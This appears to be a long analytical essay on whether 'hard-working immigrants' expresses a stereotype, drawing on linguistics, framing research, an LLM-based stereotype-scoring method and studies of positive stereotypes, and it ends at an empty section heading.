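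"Hard-working immigrants" can mean "those immigrants who work hard" (the restrictive reading) or "immigrants, who work hard" (the non-restrictive reading). The phrase can also simply describe particular people in a report of what they did.

| Sentence | Reading | What it conveys about immigrants in general |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants work hard." | Generic | States that they work hard |
| "Immigrants, who work hard, deserve the vote." | Non-restrictive | Asserts in passing that they work hard |
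| "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants." | Restrictive | Makes no claim about how many work hard, but suggests that the others should not get visas |
| "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter." | Report | Makes no claim |
| "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants." | Restrictive or non-restrictive | Depends on how the reader takes it |

Deleting the adjective helps to tell the readings apart. "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants" describes a different policy without "hard-working", so the adjective is restrictive. Deleting it from "This country depends on its hard-working immigrants" may or may not change who the sentence is about. That depends on whether the writer thinks all the country's immigrants work hard, which readers can't tell from the sentence.

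A writer accused of stereotyping might reply, "I only meant the ones who work hard." That is a legitimate clarification of the sentence about what the country depends on, but not of "Immigrants, who work hard, deserve the vote", because the clause between the commas describes immigrants in general. Even the question "Do immigrants, who work hard, deserve the vote?" commits the writer to the claim that immigrants work hard.

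The readings also suggest different contrasts. "Visas should go to hard-working immigrants" contrasts them with other immigrants, the division into deserving and undeserving that the Migrants' Rights Network booklet objects to. "Immigrants work hard" contrasts immigrants with locals, if Fraker is right. A reader who objects on behalf of immigrants who can't work may therefore have read the phrase differently from one who objects on behalf of locals. A writer can cancel either contrast. For example, adding "and so do the people who were born here" cancels the contrast with locals.

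A restrictive phrase can still be the subject of a generic. "Hard-working immigrants deserve respect" generalises about everyone in a narrower category. Rhodes and colleagues suspect that people don't essentialise categories with elaborate descriptions, such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys". "Hard-working immigrants" has only one adjective and is a stock phrase, so it is unclear whether people essentialise that category.

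The presence of a group and a trait in one sentence is poor evidence that the sentence generalises about the group. Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, collected more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages from the web, each containing a pair such as a nationality and an adjective. Annotators judged whether each sentence generalised about a group. On average, 5.9% of the sentences did, from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali.

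Their annotation manual includes two examples that resemble the running one. "Randall Lovikiv, the hard drinking Russian" does not generalise, because it describes one man, but a sentence about poverty spreading "despite the people of Laos' hard-working perseverance" does generalise. According to the manual, the second sentence "states that all people of Laos are hardworking". This is not quite right. The sentence presupposes the trait, since the question "Is poverty spreading despite the people of Laos' hard-working perseverance?" still takes the perseverance for granted. The sentence also does not say "all". The label still seems correct, because a reader has to accept a generalisation about the people of Laos to make sense of the sentence.

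Agreement was high in English (kappa 0.87) but much lower in Arabic (0.44). The manual had settled some of the hard cases in advance. The task also covered only generalisations that name both the group and the trait in one sentence. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!" The stereotype there comes mainly from "of course", which presents one man's rudeness as what anyone would expect of the French.

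### Wording and expectation

Beukeboom and Burgers bring many such cues together in their Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication framework. They argue that people's wording reflects what they expect of a group, and that hearers pick up the same expectations from it. These expectations concern how far the group's members form a coherent group, which traits they share and how fixed those traits are.

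One cue is the choice of label, since "fans" and "hooligans" can refer to the same football crowd. The label's grammatical form also matters. In one set of experiments, people who read that somebody was "a Jew" expected other typically Jewish habits more strongly than people who read that he was "Jewish". A noun tends to classify a person, while an adjective describes one quality among many. By this reasoning, "immigrants" is a stronger label than "people who have immigrated".

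Speakers can also generalise to different degrees. "This girl helped her mother yesterday" reports one act. "This girl is helpful" generalises about one person across situations, and "Girls are helpful" generalises across people as well. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) treats generalisation across people, situations and time as a central mechanism of stereotyping in language.

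A speaker can describe the same act in concrete or abstract words. "She kicks him" describes what happened, "she hates him" describes a lasting state, and "she is aggressive" describes her character. The choice partly depends on whose side the speaker is on. Anne Maass and colleagues showed this in 1989 with members of rival Italian neighbourhoods that compete in an annual horse race. Participants saw cartoons of someone from their own or the rival neighbourhood behaving well or badly, and for each cartoon they chose one of four descriptions, which ranged from a concrete action to a character trait. They preferred more abstract descriptions when their own side behaved well or their rivals behaved badly, and more concrete ones in the opposite cases.

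Maass and colleagues named this pattern the linguistic intergroup bias. It makes kindness sound like a character trait in a friend but an isolated event in a rival. Beukeboom and Burgers describe later studies with Northern and Southern Italians, in which people also used more abstract wording for behaviour that fitted a stereotype, regardless of any motive to protect their own group. An abstract description therefore isn't necessarily a sign of loyalty or hostility. The intergroup bias was stronger when people felt their group was under threat.

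This makes "hard-working immigrants" difficult to interpret. People tend to describe behaviour they expect in abstract terms, such as "hard-working", rather than concrete ones, such as "gutted fish until midnight". That suggests the writer expects immigrants to work hard. But people also put an adjective before a noun to mark an exception. Calling someone a "friendly hooligan" leaves the general view of hooligans intact. On that interpretation, someone who writes "hard-working immigrants" expects most immigrants not to be hard-working. The framework supports either conclusion, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone which is right.

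Negation can also convey a stereotype. Beukeboom and Burgers report that someone who expects refuse collectors to be stupid is more likely to call a clever one "not stupid" than "smart". *How Language Contributes to Stereotype Formation* (2020) tested the effect on 423 people who read remarks about an unfamiliar group. Readers judged the group less competent when its competent behaviour was described as "not stupid" rather than "smart", and they saw incompetent behaviour as more essential to the group. This suggests that "Immigrants aren't lazy" is a worse defence of immigrants than "Immigrants work hard", because it still brings up laziness.

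An ironic remark can also reveal an expectation. "What a neat person", said in a messy room, makes most sense if the speaker expected the room to be tidy. Explanations can do the same, because people more often explain behaviour that goes against a stereotype, as in "the man is crying because he has had a rough day", than behaviour that fits it.

Much of the evidence for these cues comes from experiments that varied one cue at a time in artificial sentences. Beukeboom and Burgers acknowledge this and suggest that in ordinary language one cue might compensate for another.

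### Turning the framework into a score

*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) turns the framework into questions that a language model answers about a sentence. The model identifies whether the sentence contains a label for a social group or one of its members, and whether that label is a noun. It classifies the label as positive, negative or neutral, and as referring to the whole group, a subset or an individual. Other questions cover whether the sentence describes a lasting trait or one act, whether it does so in abstract or concrete terms, and whether it gives an explanation. The model also identifies words such as "always" and "unexpectedly", which mark behaviour as typical or exceptional.

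The answers feed into a formula:

score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + βₙAₙ

Each A is 1 if a particular answer applies, such as "the label refers to the whole group", and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the weight of that answer, and β₀ is a starting value. A sentence with no group label scores 0. To learn the weights, Görge and colleagues took 100 stereotyped sentences about race or gender from CrowS-Pairs, a collection written by crowd workers. Two annotators answered the questions for each sentence, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.96. The researchers then used linear regression to find the weights that best reproduced ratings from an earlier study, in which people picked the strongest and weakest stereotypes from sets of four sentences.

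A reader can score a new sentence by hand if they find a published example with the same answers. The table shows scores found this way for three sentences about immigrants.

| Question | "Immigrants are hard-working." | "These immigrants are hard-working." | "These immigrants gutted fish last night." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the label | Noun | Noun | Noun |
| Tone of the label | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
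| Who the label covers | Whole group | Subset | Subset |
| Trait or act | Lasting trait | Lasting trait | One act |
| Wording | Abstract | Abstract | Concrete |
| Explanation | None | None | None |
| Score | 0.629 | 0.601 | 0.562 |

The scores fall in the order the framework predicts, but the highest and lowest differ by only 0.067. When Görge and colleagues applied the formula to 483 further sentences, its scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.07.

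An average error of 0.07 is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the ratings fall between 0.3 and 0.7. For the 26 sentences that the appendix lists with both scores, the formula's average error is about 0.07, while guessing the average human rating every time would give an error of about 0.08. These sentences are illustrations and may not be typical, but they suggest that grammar explains only a small part of why some stereotypes seem stronger to people than others.

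The phrase "hard-working immigrants" is harder to score. The published prompt covers only race and gender, so a model that followed it literally would find no relevant label and give a score of 0. Replacing those categories with immigration status solves this, and Görge and colleagues designed the prompt to allow such changes. But the model also has to extract the full label, including adjectives. In "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter", the label would be "hard-working immigrants" and the information about them would be that they kept the cannery open. Under the scheme, the sentence would then count as a report of one act. "Hard-working" could affect the score only through the tone of the label, and it might not affect it even then, since the annotators marked "the respected CEO" as neutral.

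Two larger models, GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, matched the human annotators' answers 83% and 81% of the time on average. Both were much better at finding labels than at judging wording. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time about whether a sentence had a group label, but only 67% of the time about whether a description was abstract or concrete. The restrictive reading of "hard-working immigrants" depends on distinguishing a subset from the whole group, and both models had particular trouble recognising subsets. On F1, a measure that combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its answers are correct, GPT-4 scored 90% for whole groups and 46% for subsets, and Llama scored 86% and 31%.

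The learned weights support the framework less strongly than Görge and colleagues claim. The weights for words such as "always" were initially the opposite of what the framework predicts, probably because the sample had few examples, and the researchers dropped that question before concluding that the weights strongly confirm their approach. The sample also contained only stereotypes, so the results don't show that the score can separate stereotypes from harmless sentences. "Men get hungry when they work hard" scores 0.629, the same as "All Black people are thugs, you shouldn't trust them."

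The main objection to the scheme is that it leaves out irony, the significance of negation and knowledge of the world, which many implicit stereotypes depend on. Görge and colleagues left these out deliberately, so that an annotator or model could answer the questions from the language alone, with as little interpretation as possible, and a model's own biases would not affect the score. They also point out that human ratings can be hard to explain. The raters scored the sentence about thugs at 0.537, lower than "Blacks don't get into nature very much" at 0.608.

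There is a stronger reason to exclude world knowledge from an annotation scheme than to exclude irony. In the study of Italian tweets described earlier, annotators agreed moderately about irony but hardly at all about which stereotypes depended on world knowledge. A scheme could probably include irony with some loss of consistency. World knowledge is harder to add because people disagree about how much of it a reader may use.

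Leaving both out causes considerable scoring errors. "Ben's mom said no because Jeremy is black" scores 0.514, the same as a sentence about Jamal making an athletic play in a game, but human raters gave the first 0.626 and the second 0.324. "Immigrants aren't lazy" would get the same 0.629 as "Immigrants are hard-working", despite the evidence that readers respond differently to negation. The speechwriter's "Some of us still get up in the morning" would score 0 because it contains no label for immigrants.

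## Word choice, framing and omission

A text can be biased even if every sentence is accurate and neutral in tone. Writers choose which facts to put first and which to leave out, and no list of biased words will reveal those choices. To see them, a reader has to compare the text with others the writer could have written about the same events.

### Framing, loaded words and doubt

This kind of selection is usually called framing. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, defined it in 1993 as a matter of "selection and salience", in a passage quoted on the web page *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. A writer picks certain parts of a situation and makes them prominent, which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. "Hard-working immigrants" fits this definition because the writer could have mentioned these people's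 children, languages or politics but chose their work.

Loaded wording can add a judgement without changing which fact is reported, as when "Forty immigrants moved to the town" becomes "Forty immigrants swamped the town". Other wording affects whether readers believe a claim. "The manager pointed out that the cannery needed them" presents the need as a fact, while replacing "pointed out" with "claimed" casts doubt on it.

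In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky found both problems in text that Wikipedia's contributors had edited to remove bias. They call loaded wording "framing bias", a much narrower use of "framing" than Entman's. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues collected 180,000 pairs of sentences from such edits to train software to make similar ones. These pairs are useful for studying loaded or doubtful wording, since an editor can replace "swamped" or "claimed" and leave the rest alone. They are less useful for studying selection, because an article can leave out a whole subject without containing a sentence that needs an edit.

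### One winter, three ways

Suppose four things happened in a town one winter. The cannery hired 40 immigrants in November, it stayed open until spring, six of the new workers injured their hands on the gutting line, and rents in the town rose by 8%. The local newspaper could report this as follows:

> The cannery stayed open until spring after hiring 40 immigrants in November. Six of them injured their hands on the gutting line, and rents in the town rose by 8%.

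The subject is the cannery's survival, and "after" suggests that the immigrants made it possible. The injuries and the rents look like side effects. A different reporter might begin with the rents:

> Rents in the town rose by 8% this winter, after the cannery hired 40 immigrants in November. The cannery stayed open until spring, and six of the immigrants injured their hands on the gutting line.

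Now the rents are the problem, and "after" suggests that the immigrants caused it. The remedies that come to mind are more housing or fewer arrivals. A third reporter might begin with the injuries:

> Six workers injured their hands on the cannery's gutting line this winter. They were among 40 immigrants the cannery hired in November. It stayed open until spring, and rents in the town rose by 8%.

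This version calls the injured people "workers" before it mentions that they are immigrants. It frames the problem as safety, makes the cannery look responsible, and makes an inspection the obvious remedy.

All three versions contain the same four facts, and none has a loaded word. A hostile editor could add one ("a wave of 40 immigrants") or cast doubt ("the cannery claims it needed them"), but the order of the facts and the word "after" already create much of the slant. Someone who read only one version would have trouble noticing its frame.

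### Experiments on labels

*Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod, Choung and colleagues, 2022) bases its model of framing research on the premise that units of text of different sizes can carry a frame. The smallest is a single word. For example, American campaigners have argued for years over whether to call people without legal status "illegal" or "undocumented".

Political scientists would call this a choice between equivalency frames, which describe the same thing in logically equivalent words. An issue frame instead stresses one consideration over others. For example, people are more willing to let the Ku Klux Klan hold a rally if they hear it described as a matter of free speech rather than public safety.

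Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, tested both kinds of frame in an online survey of 2,188 Americans in November 2007. Respondents gave their views on three policies. Each question referred at random to "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized" immigrants, and the description of the policy also varied. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (most restrictive) to 2 (most permissive).

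The labels had no significant effect on any of the three policies. Opposition to legalisation was even slightly lower when the question said "illegal", though the difference could easily be chance. The descriptions of the policies had clearer effects:

| Policy | Change in wording | Shift towards the permissive end |
|---|---|---|
| Legalisation | "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" instead of "amnesty" | About 0.7 points |
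| Legal status for graduates who enrol in college or the military (the DREAM Act) | Adds "who came to the U.S. as young children" | 0.34 points |
| Citizenship for everyone born in the country | Attributes the rule to "the Constitution" instead of "current law" | 0.24 points |

Merolla and colleagues conclude that campaigners would do better to work on how they describe policies than on what they call immigrants. But some of the changes to the question wording also changed the policy respondents were asked about. Adding "who came to the U.S. as young children" narrows the group that would benefit, and changing the Constitution is a more drastic step than changing a law. Some respondents may have answered differently because the policy was different, rather than because the emphasis swayed them.

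The labels did seem to matter to immigrants and their children. First-generation immigrants were less likely to give the most permissive answer on the DREAM Act when the question used "undocumented" (by about 10 percentage points) or "unauthorized" (by about 14) rather than "illegal". Among the second generation, the differences were 5.5 and 7.5 points. Merolla and colleagues think these respondents were reacting against a hostile label. That is plausible, but the researchers had tested whether the labels' effect varied with any of five respondent characteristics, and the differences for "undocumented" were significant only by a lenient standard.

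The null result concerns only opinions about policy in 2007, when "undocumented" was rare. In seven American news outlets between 2007 and 2011, Merolla and colleagues found "illegal" in 96% of stories about people without legal status. They suggest that many respondents already had a picture of these immigrants that was too firm for a different adjective to change. They also note that a label may affect how the people it describes see themselves, which a survey of voters would miss.

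### Comparisons and the standard they imply

Equivalent wording can change readers' opinions when it suggests what the writer considers normal. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 Americans a report of research that had found girls and boys equally good at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half read that boys do as well as girls. They all then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled.

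Most participants (71%) said the statements they had read influenced their choice. Of these participants, 51% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 29% did after reading that boys do as well as girls. Of those who didn't cite the statements, 77% and 35% chose boys. "Girls do as well as boys" treats boys as the standard that girls have reached, and many readers seem to have inferred that boys are naturally better. Readers may have discounted the statements more when they were more noticeable.

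The effect doesn't depend on an existing stereotype. When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, 65% of participants chose Montana if it was the standard and 43% if Wyoming was. In both experiments, people who were better at working out what such comparisons imply were more likely to choose the group used as the standard. The forced choice probably exaggerates the effect because participants couldn't answer that the groups were equal, but weighting answers by confidence gave similar results.

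By the same logic, "Immigrants work as hard as locals" makes locals the standard. "Immigrants and locals work equally hard" should avoid this because it doesn't use either group as the standard.

### Missing agents, comparisons and groups

A passive sentence lets a writer leave out who did something. For example, "Twelve immigrants were underpaid" omits the employer named in "The cannery underpaid 12 immigrants." The passive doesn't require this omission, since "Twelve immigrants were underpaid by the cannery" is also passive. A writer may also leave out the employer for innocent reasons, such as not knowing who it was or having mentioned the cannery one sentence earlier.

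Holmes and colleagues cite work by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky showing that subtle differences in language affect how much blame and financial liability people assign. Those experiments compared sentences like "she tore the cloth" with ones like "the cloth tore", so they support the worry about passives only indirectly.

Missing comparisons often mislead readers. "Immigrants committed 30 thefts in the town last year" sounds alarming, but less so if the town had 300 thefts and immigrants are 15% of its residents, because they then committed only 10% of the thefts.

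A writer can also mention a person's group mainly when it fits an expectation. Suppose a newspaper reports 50 burglaries in a year, 10 of them committed by immigrants. It mentions the burglar's origin in 9 of those 10 stories but in only 2 of the other 40. Even if every story is accurate, 9 of the 11 stories that mention an origin (82%) are about immigrants, who committed only 20% of the burglaries.

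News counts by Merolla and colleagues show that newspapers can differ in which stories they select even when their wording is similar. In the conservative *Washington Times*, 75% of stories about immigration dealt with people without legal status, compared with 37% in the *Washington Post*. Both papers nearly always used the word "illegal" in these stories (100% in the *Times* and 89% in the *Post*). Someone who looked only for loaded labels would have found the papers quite similar and missed the larger difference in what they covered.

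### Speakers who give the favourable half

People also leave things out when they describe someone they have mixed feelings about. *Stereotyping by Omission* (Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, 2012) reports five studies of this, which sorted descriptions by warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend).

In Study 1, each of 120 students imagined a fellow student called Pat, who was either intelligent or unintelligent and either kind or unkind. The students rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to say various things about Pat to an acquaintance. When Pat was kind but unintelligent, "nice" scored 5.5 and "nice but stupid" scored 2.1. When Pat was intelligent but unkind, "smart" scored 4.9 and "smart but mean" scored 3.5. When Pat was neither intelligent nor kind, the students were unlikely to make any of the statements, including false praise.

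Studies 2 and 3 varied the audience. In Study 2, Pat was Black, and 96 non-Black students rated the statements for all three audiences. In Study 3, the description didn't mention race, and each of 207 students rated the statements for only one audience. The table shows how much higher students rated the favourable half than the full description.

| Pat's behaviour | Study | To oneself | To a close friend | To acquaintances |
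|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent but unkind | 2 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 2.33 |
| Intelligent but unkind | 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Kind but unintelligent | 2 | 2.18 | 3.28 | 3.75 |
| Kind but unintelligent | 3 | 1.21 | 2.22 | 3.16 |

The gap grew as the audience became more public, including when the students in Study 3 described Pat in their own words. Their worries about seeming gossipy or judgmental statistically accounted for the effect of the audience, while their concerns about honesty and their uncertainty about Pat did not. This is suggestive, but the students reported their worries after writing the descriptions, so they may partly have been explaining their choices to themselves.

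Study 4 was about stereotypes of groups. In 1932, researchers gave Princeton students a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to pick those that seemed most typical of each of ten ethnic and national groups. Other researchers repeated this in 1950 and 1967, and Bergsieker and colleagues did so with 135 students in 2000 and 2007. They scored the most common choices for each group on warmth and competence, from −2 to 2, giving a 0 when none of these adjectives concerned that dimension.

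| Average score | 1932 | 1950 | 1967 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of seven groups with a cold stereotype in 1932 | −0.63 | −0.57 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Warmth of three groups with a warm stereotype in 1932 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Competence of two groups with an incompetent stereotype in 1932 | −1.32 | −0.81 | −1.25 | 0.00 |
| Competence of seven groups with a competent stereotype in 1932 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

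On average, the negative half of these stereotypes faded to neutral over 75 years and the positive half mostly remained, but individual groups fit this pattern less well. The stereotype of African Americans lost its favourable half as well as its unfavourable one, as the warmth score fell from 0.45 to 0. The most common adjectives for them in the latest survey were "loud", "loyal to family ties" and "talkative", none of which counts as warmth or competence. The Irish had lost a favourable score for competence by 1950.

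The adjectives also don't show whether students had stopped believing the negative half of the stereotype or only stopped reporting it. Bergsieker and colleagues favour the second explanation, because norms against prejudice had become much stronger, but they acknowledge that these data can't test it.

Study 5 tested whether the limit of five adjectives per group had kept people from choosing negative ones. One sample of 258 students rated the groups from the adjectives alone, without knowing which groups they described, and another 165 rated the named groups directly. Both methods gave most groups a favourable score on one dimension and a roughly neutral score on the other, which makes it unlikely that the limit had this effect. Germans, Chinese and Japanese people, for example, were rated as highly competent but neither warm nor cold. In Study 4, the most common adjective for all three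 had been "industrious", the closest word on the list to "hard-working".

### Hearers who supply the other half

If speakers often leave out the unfavourable half, listeners may learn to notice the omission. Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012), in *The innuendo effect*, asked 139 students to imagine choosing a fourth member for a group that was planning a trip or working on a class project. Two members who had already met a candidate, again called Pat, paused and then gave one of three descriptions. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how warm and competent the speakers seemed to find Pat and whether Pat would make a good member.

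| What the speakers said about Pat | Warmth | Competence | Suitable for the trip | Suitable for the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made "a very positive overall impression" | 4.98 | 5.02 | 4.15 | 5.26 |
| "Very smart, hard-working, and competent" | 3.84 | 5.78 | 3.17 | 4.81 |
| "Very nice, sociable, and outgoing" | 5.59 | 4.18 | 3.81 | 3.96 |

In a study by Kervyn and colleagues, calling a person named Pat hard-working and competent made Pat seem less warm, and less welcome on a trip, than general praise did. Calling Pat nice similarly made Pat seem less competent and less suited to a project. The researchers call this negative inference from positive information the innuendo effect.

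"Negative" may be too strong, because the warmth rating of 3.84 is just below the middle of the scale and the competence rating of 4.18 is just above it. The comparison is with "a very positive overall impression", which hearers could reasonably take to cover both warmth and competence. Hearers seem mostly to have withheld credit for the quality the speakers hadn't mentioned, without assuming that Pat lacked it, but this still made Pat a less attractive companion.

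The effect can also survive retelling. In a second experiment, 102 students read about a candidate called either Ryan or Molly and wrote descriptions, which another 161 adults then read. When the original speakers had praised only Molly's niceness for the class project, the new readers rated her competence at 3.78, against 5.40 after general praise. For Ryan, the ratings were 4.74 and 4.57, so the doubt about competence disappeared in the retelling. The students hadn't rated Ryan and Molly significantly differently in this respect. But the gender difference is uncertain, because everyone in a given condition read the same 9 to 16 descriptions, and a few unusual ones could have produced it.

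Hearers who infer a hidden criticism will also often be wrong about the speaker. In Study 1 by Bergsieker and colleagues, students who knew that Pat was both intelligent and kind gave an average rating of 5.1 to saying only "smart" or only "nice". Students who knew that Pat was unkind gave a similar rating, 4.9, to saying only "smart". People with no criticism to withhold also give one-sided praise, so such praise is weak evidence of a mixed opinion.

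These experiments were about individuals, so they don't show that readers of "hard-working immigrants" conclude that immigrants are unfriendly. Bergsieker and colleagues list the effect of praising groups as a question for future research. Omitting a quality also implies more when the audience expected to hear about it. Grice's reference letter works as a criticism because everyone knows that a reference for a philosophy student should discuss philosophy, but there is no such agreement about what most texts should contain.

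### What belonged in the text

Every text leaves out most of what could be said about its subject, so a critic can always find something missing. A charge of biased omission therefore needs a standard for what the writer should have included.

News coverage doesn't have to match population shares, though that standard is appealing because it can be measured. Merolla and colleagues put the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States at about 11 million, and the country had roughly 40 million foreign-born residents in 2010, so a little over a quarter of them lacked legal status. In the news counts, unauthorised immigrants were the subject of 23% of immigration stories in the *New York Times*, which is fairly close to that share, and 73% on Fox News, which is far above it. However, Congress spent part of this period debating legalisation, and an outlet that followed the debate closely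 would have a good reason to exceed a quarter.

Comparing a text with other writers' work avoids the need for a census, but the result depends on which writers are chosen. Across all seven outlets, 42% of immigration stories were about people without legal status. More than a third of the stories came from the *New York Times*, however, and weighting each outlet equally raises the average to 48%. Outlets can also share a bias. Nearly all of them used "illegal", so none would stand out for using it.

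A critic could check whether a writer treats groups consistently, which doesn't require deciding how much detail is right. A newspaper that mentions a burglar's origin mainly when the burglar is an immigrant fails this test. Checking consistency usually takes many texts, and a newspaper could pass while leaving out injuries to people of every group. Differences between groups also matter to some stories, so an article about visas has to mention nationality even though an article about burglary usually doesn't.

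It makes more sense to judge omissions in a single text by what its readers need. A report on why the cannery stayed open should mention its workers, but it can leave out the town's goalkeeper. But the writer chooses the text's purpose, so a reporter who sets out to explain the rise in rents has an excuse for leaving out the injuries, even if the injuries were the more important news.

A stricter test is whether the missing fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. The total number of thefts in the town passes easily. Many other facts are harder to judge, because reasonable readers draw different conclusions from the same text, and each side can keep proposing facts that would help its case.

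Consistency seems to be the best standard for judging a pattern across texts. For a single text, the best standard seems to be the effect on the reader's conclusion, provided that the critic names the missing fact and the conclusion it would change. For example, the sentence "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter" leaves out immigrants who can't work. In a report about the cannery, mentioning them wouldn't change the conclusion that the workers kept it open. In an editorial using the same sentence to argue for more visas, the omission could matter a great deal, because readers would be deciding what should happen to people the sentence doesn't mention.

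## Whether praise for a group can be a stereotype

A positive stereotype is a favourable generalisation about a group, such as that its members work hard. People who call "hard-working immigrants" biased usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. The phrase attributes hard work to people as immigrants.
2. Attributing a trait to people as members of a group is stereotyping, whether or not the trait is flattering.
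3. Stereotyping, even when it is kind, is a bias worth flagging.

If these premises are true, the phrase is biased and an editor should flag it. Someone who disagrees has to reject at least one of them. The common defences, which are not all objections to the same premise, are that the phrase describes particular people, that it is true, that it answers an insult and that immigrants like it.

### Whether the phrase is about immigrants as such

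As the different readings showed, the phrase "hard-working immigrants" describes immigrants in general as hard-working in some sentences but not in others. The editor who wrote "Hard-working immigrants kept the cannery open this winter" can fairly say that the workers were immigrants and worked hard, and that she never linked the two.

A critic could answer that many readers had made the link before she wrote anything. In *All Immigrants Are Not Alike*, Savaş, Greenwood and colleagues (2021) asked 92 Americans in 2017 to list the traits that came to mind for "immigrant" or for narrower groups such as "Nigerian immigrant". "Hard-working" was the most common answer, nearly three times as frequent as the next. A reader who already holds this generalisation may take the cannery as another example of it.

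Readers also generalise from single cases. *Narratives Shape Cognitive Representations of Immigrants and Immigration-Policy Preferences* describes two online experiments, with 1,054 American adults in total, that used stories about individual immigrant men. The stories changed how participants pictured people of those nationalities in general. So a newspaper could strengthen a generalisation even if it printed only accurate reports about particular workers.

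But that is an effect on readers, and the premise is about what the phrase attributes to people. If every true report that might encourage a generalisation counted as one, a journalist could hardly mention a hard-working immigrant. It seems better to accept that the premise is false for the cannery report. A critic who suspects the newspaper of bias can check whether it also calls the locals on the gutting line "hard-working" or just "workers".

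### Whether flattery makes a difference

Under the definition given earlier, "Immigrants work hard" expresses a stereotype even though the trait is good. That definition is slightly too broad, because "Immigrants have moved from another country" also attributes something to people as immigrants but stereotypes nobody. It should cover only traits that members of the group could lack.

But a definition can't show that flattering generalisations deserve as much suspicion as insulting ones. The best reason to think they do would be evidence that the two have similar effects. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, looked for such evidence using invented newspaper articles about research supposedly published in *Science* and *Nature*. One article reported that Black people had scored higher than white people on a test of athletic ability,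 and another that they had scored lower on a test of intelligence.

Readers were less suspicious of the favourable article, which was about athletics. In the first study, of 52 students, 44% of those who read it detected bias when the researchers asked, compared with 74% of those who read the article about intelligence. In the second study, of 48 students, the article about intelligence provoked more negative emotions than a neutral article about the seabed, but the article about athletics did not.

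Two further studies and a replication tested how the articles affected readers' beliefs. Participants rated how much nature explains differences between Black and white people, or how likely various men were to cheat or commit a crime. For participants who rated the men, the unfavourable article said that Black people were more violent, not that they were less intelligent.

| Average rating, from 1 to 9 | Participants recruited | After the favourable article | After the unfavourable article | After the seabed article |
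|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature explains the differences | 154 | 6.04 | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Nature explains the differences (replication) | 98 | 6.97 | 5.77 | 5.67 |
| Men with stereotypically Black names would cheat or commit a crime | 107 | 5.27 | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| White men would cheat or commit a crime | 107 | 4.74 | 4.53 | 4.38 |

The third row shows a surprising result. People who had read that Black people were better athletes thought Black men were more likely to be criminals than people who had read that Black people were more violent did. Kay and colleagues suggest that readers resist an insult but don't question a compliment, and that the compliment then brings other beliefs about the group to mind. They acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation.

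The evidence is fairly thin. The samples were small, and several of the key differences were only narrowly statistically significant. All the studies used one favourable stereotype, about a physical ability, and the article participants read said the difference was already present in childhood. Kay and colleagues point out that presenting the claim as a scientific finding may itself have suggested a biological cause. "Immigrants work hard" is about conduct, and the earlier experiments on invented groups suggest that adults are less likely to attribute a group's beliefs or customs to its inner nature than its physical features. The results show that a compliment to a group can have some of the effects of an insult, but not that "Immigrants work hard" has them.

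### Whether it matters that the generalisation is true

People's first defence of such praise is probably that immigrants do work hard. Psychologists have argued for decades about how accurate stereotypes are. Lee Jussim contends that many of them match measured differences between groups quite well. Critics reply that the match depends on what researchers measure, and that a belief can be right about an average and still mislead people about individuals.

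Research on beliefs about immigrants gives both sides some support. In *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed 22,506 non-immigrants in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States in 2018. Where local unemployment among immigrants was one percentage point higher, respondents' estimates of immigrants' unemployment were about 0.6 points higher, so their beliefs partly tracked reality. But they also tended to exaggerate real differences between immigrants and non-immigrants. In all six countries, they thought immigrants were less educated, more often unemployed and more reliant on government transfers than they were.

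None of these figures measures effort. An unemployment rate depends on visa rules and on who is hiring, and someone can work hard at caring for a parent without having a job. To see what accuracy would settle, suppose that researchers did agree on a measure, and that 70% of immigrants and 60% of locals counted as hard-working. "Immigrants work hard" would then be a reasonable generalisation, and so would the claim that more of them do than locals. Now pick one immigrant and one local at random:

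- The chance that only the immigrant is hard-working is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%.
- The chance that only the local is hard-working is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%.
- In the remaining 54% of pairs, either both are hard-working or neither is.

An employer who always preferred the immigrant would be right about the averages but pick the wrong person in 18% of these pairs.

It is simpler to accept that a stereotype can be true than to reserve the word for false or exaggerated generalisations, as some people do. Under that narrower definition, nobody could say whether "Immigrants work hard" was a stereotype until somebody had measured how hard immigrants work, which is impractical for an editor or an annotator. If a stereotype is true, readers who judge phrases by their accuracy have a reason to doubt that it is a bias worth flagging, but its truth does little to satisfy readers who think people should be judged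 as individuals.

### What the people being praised hear

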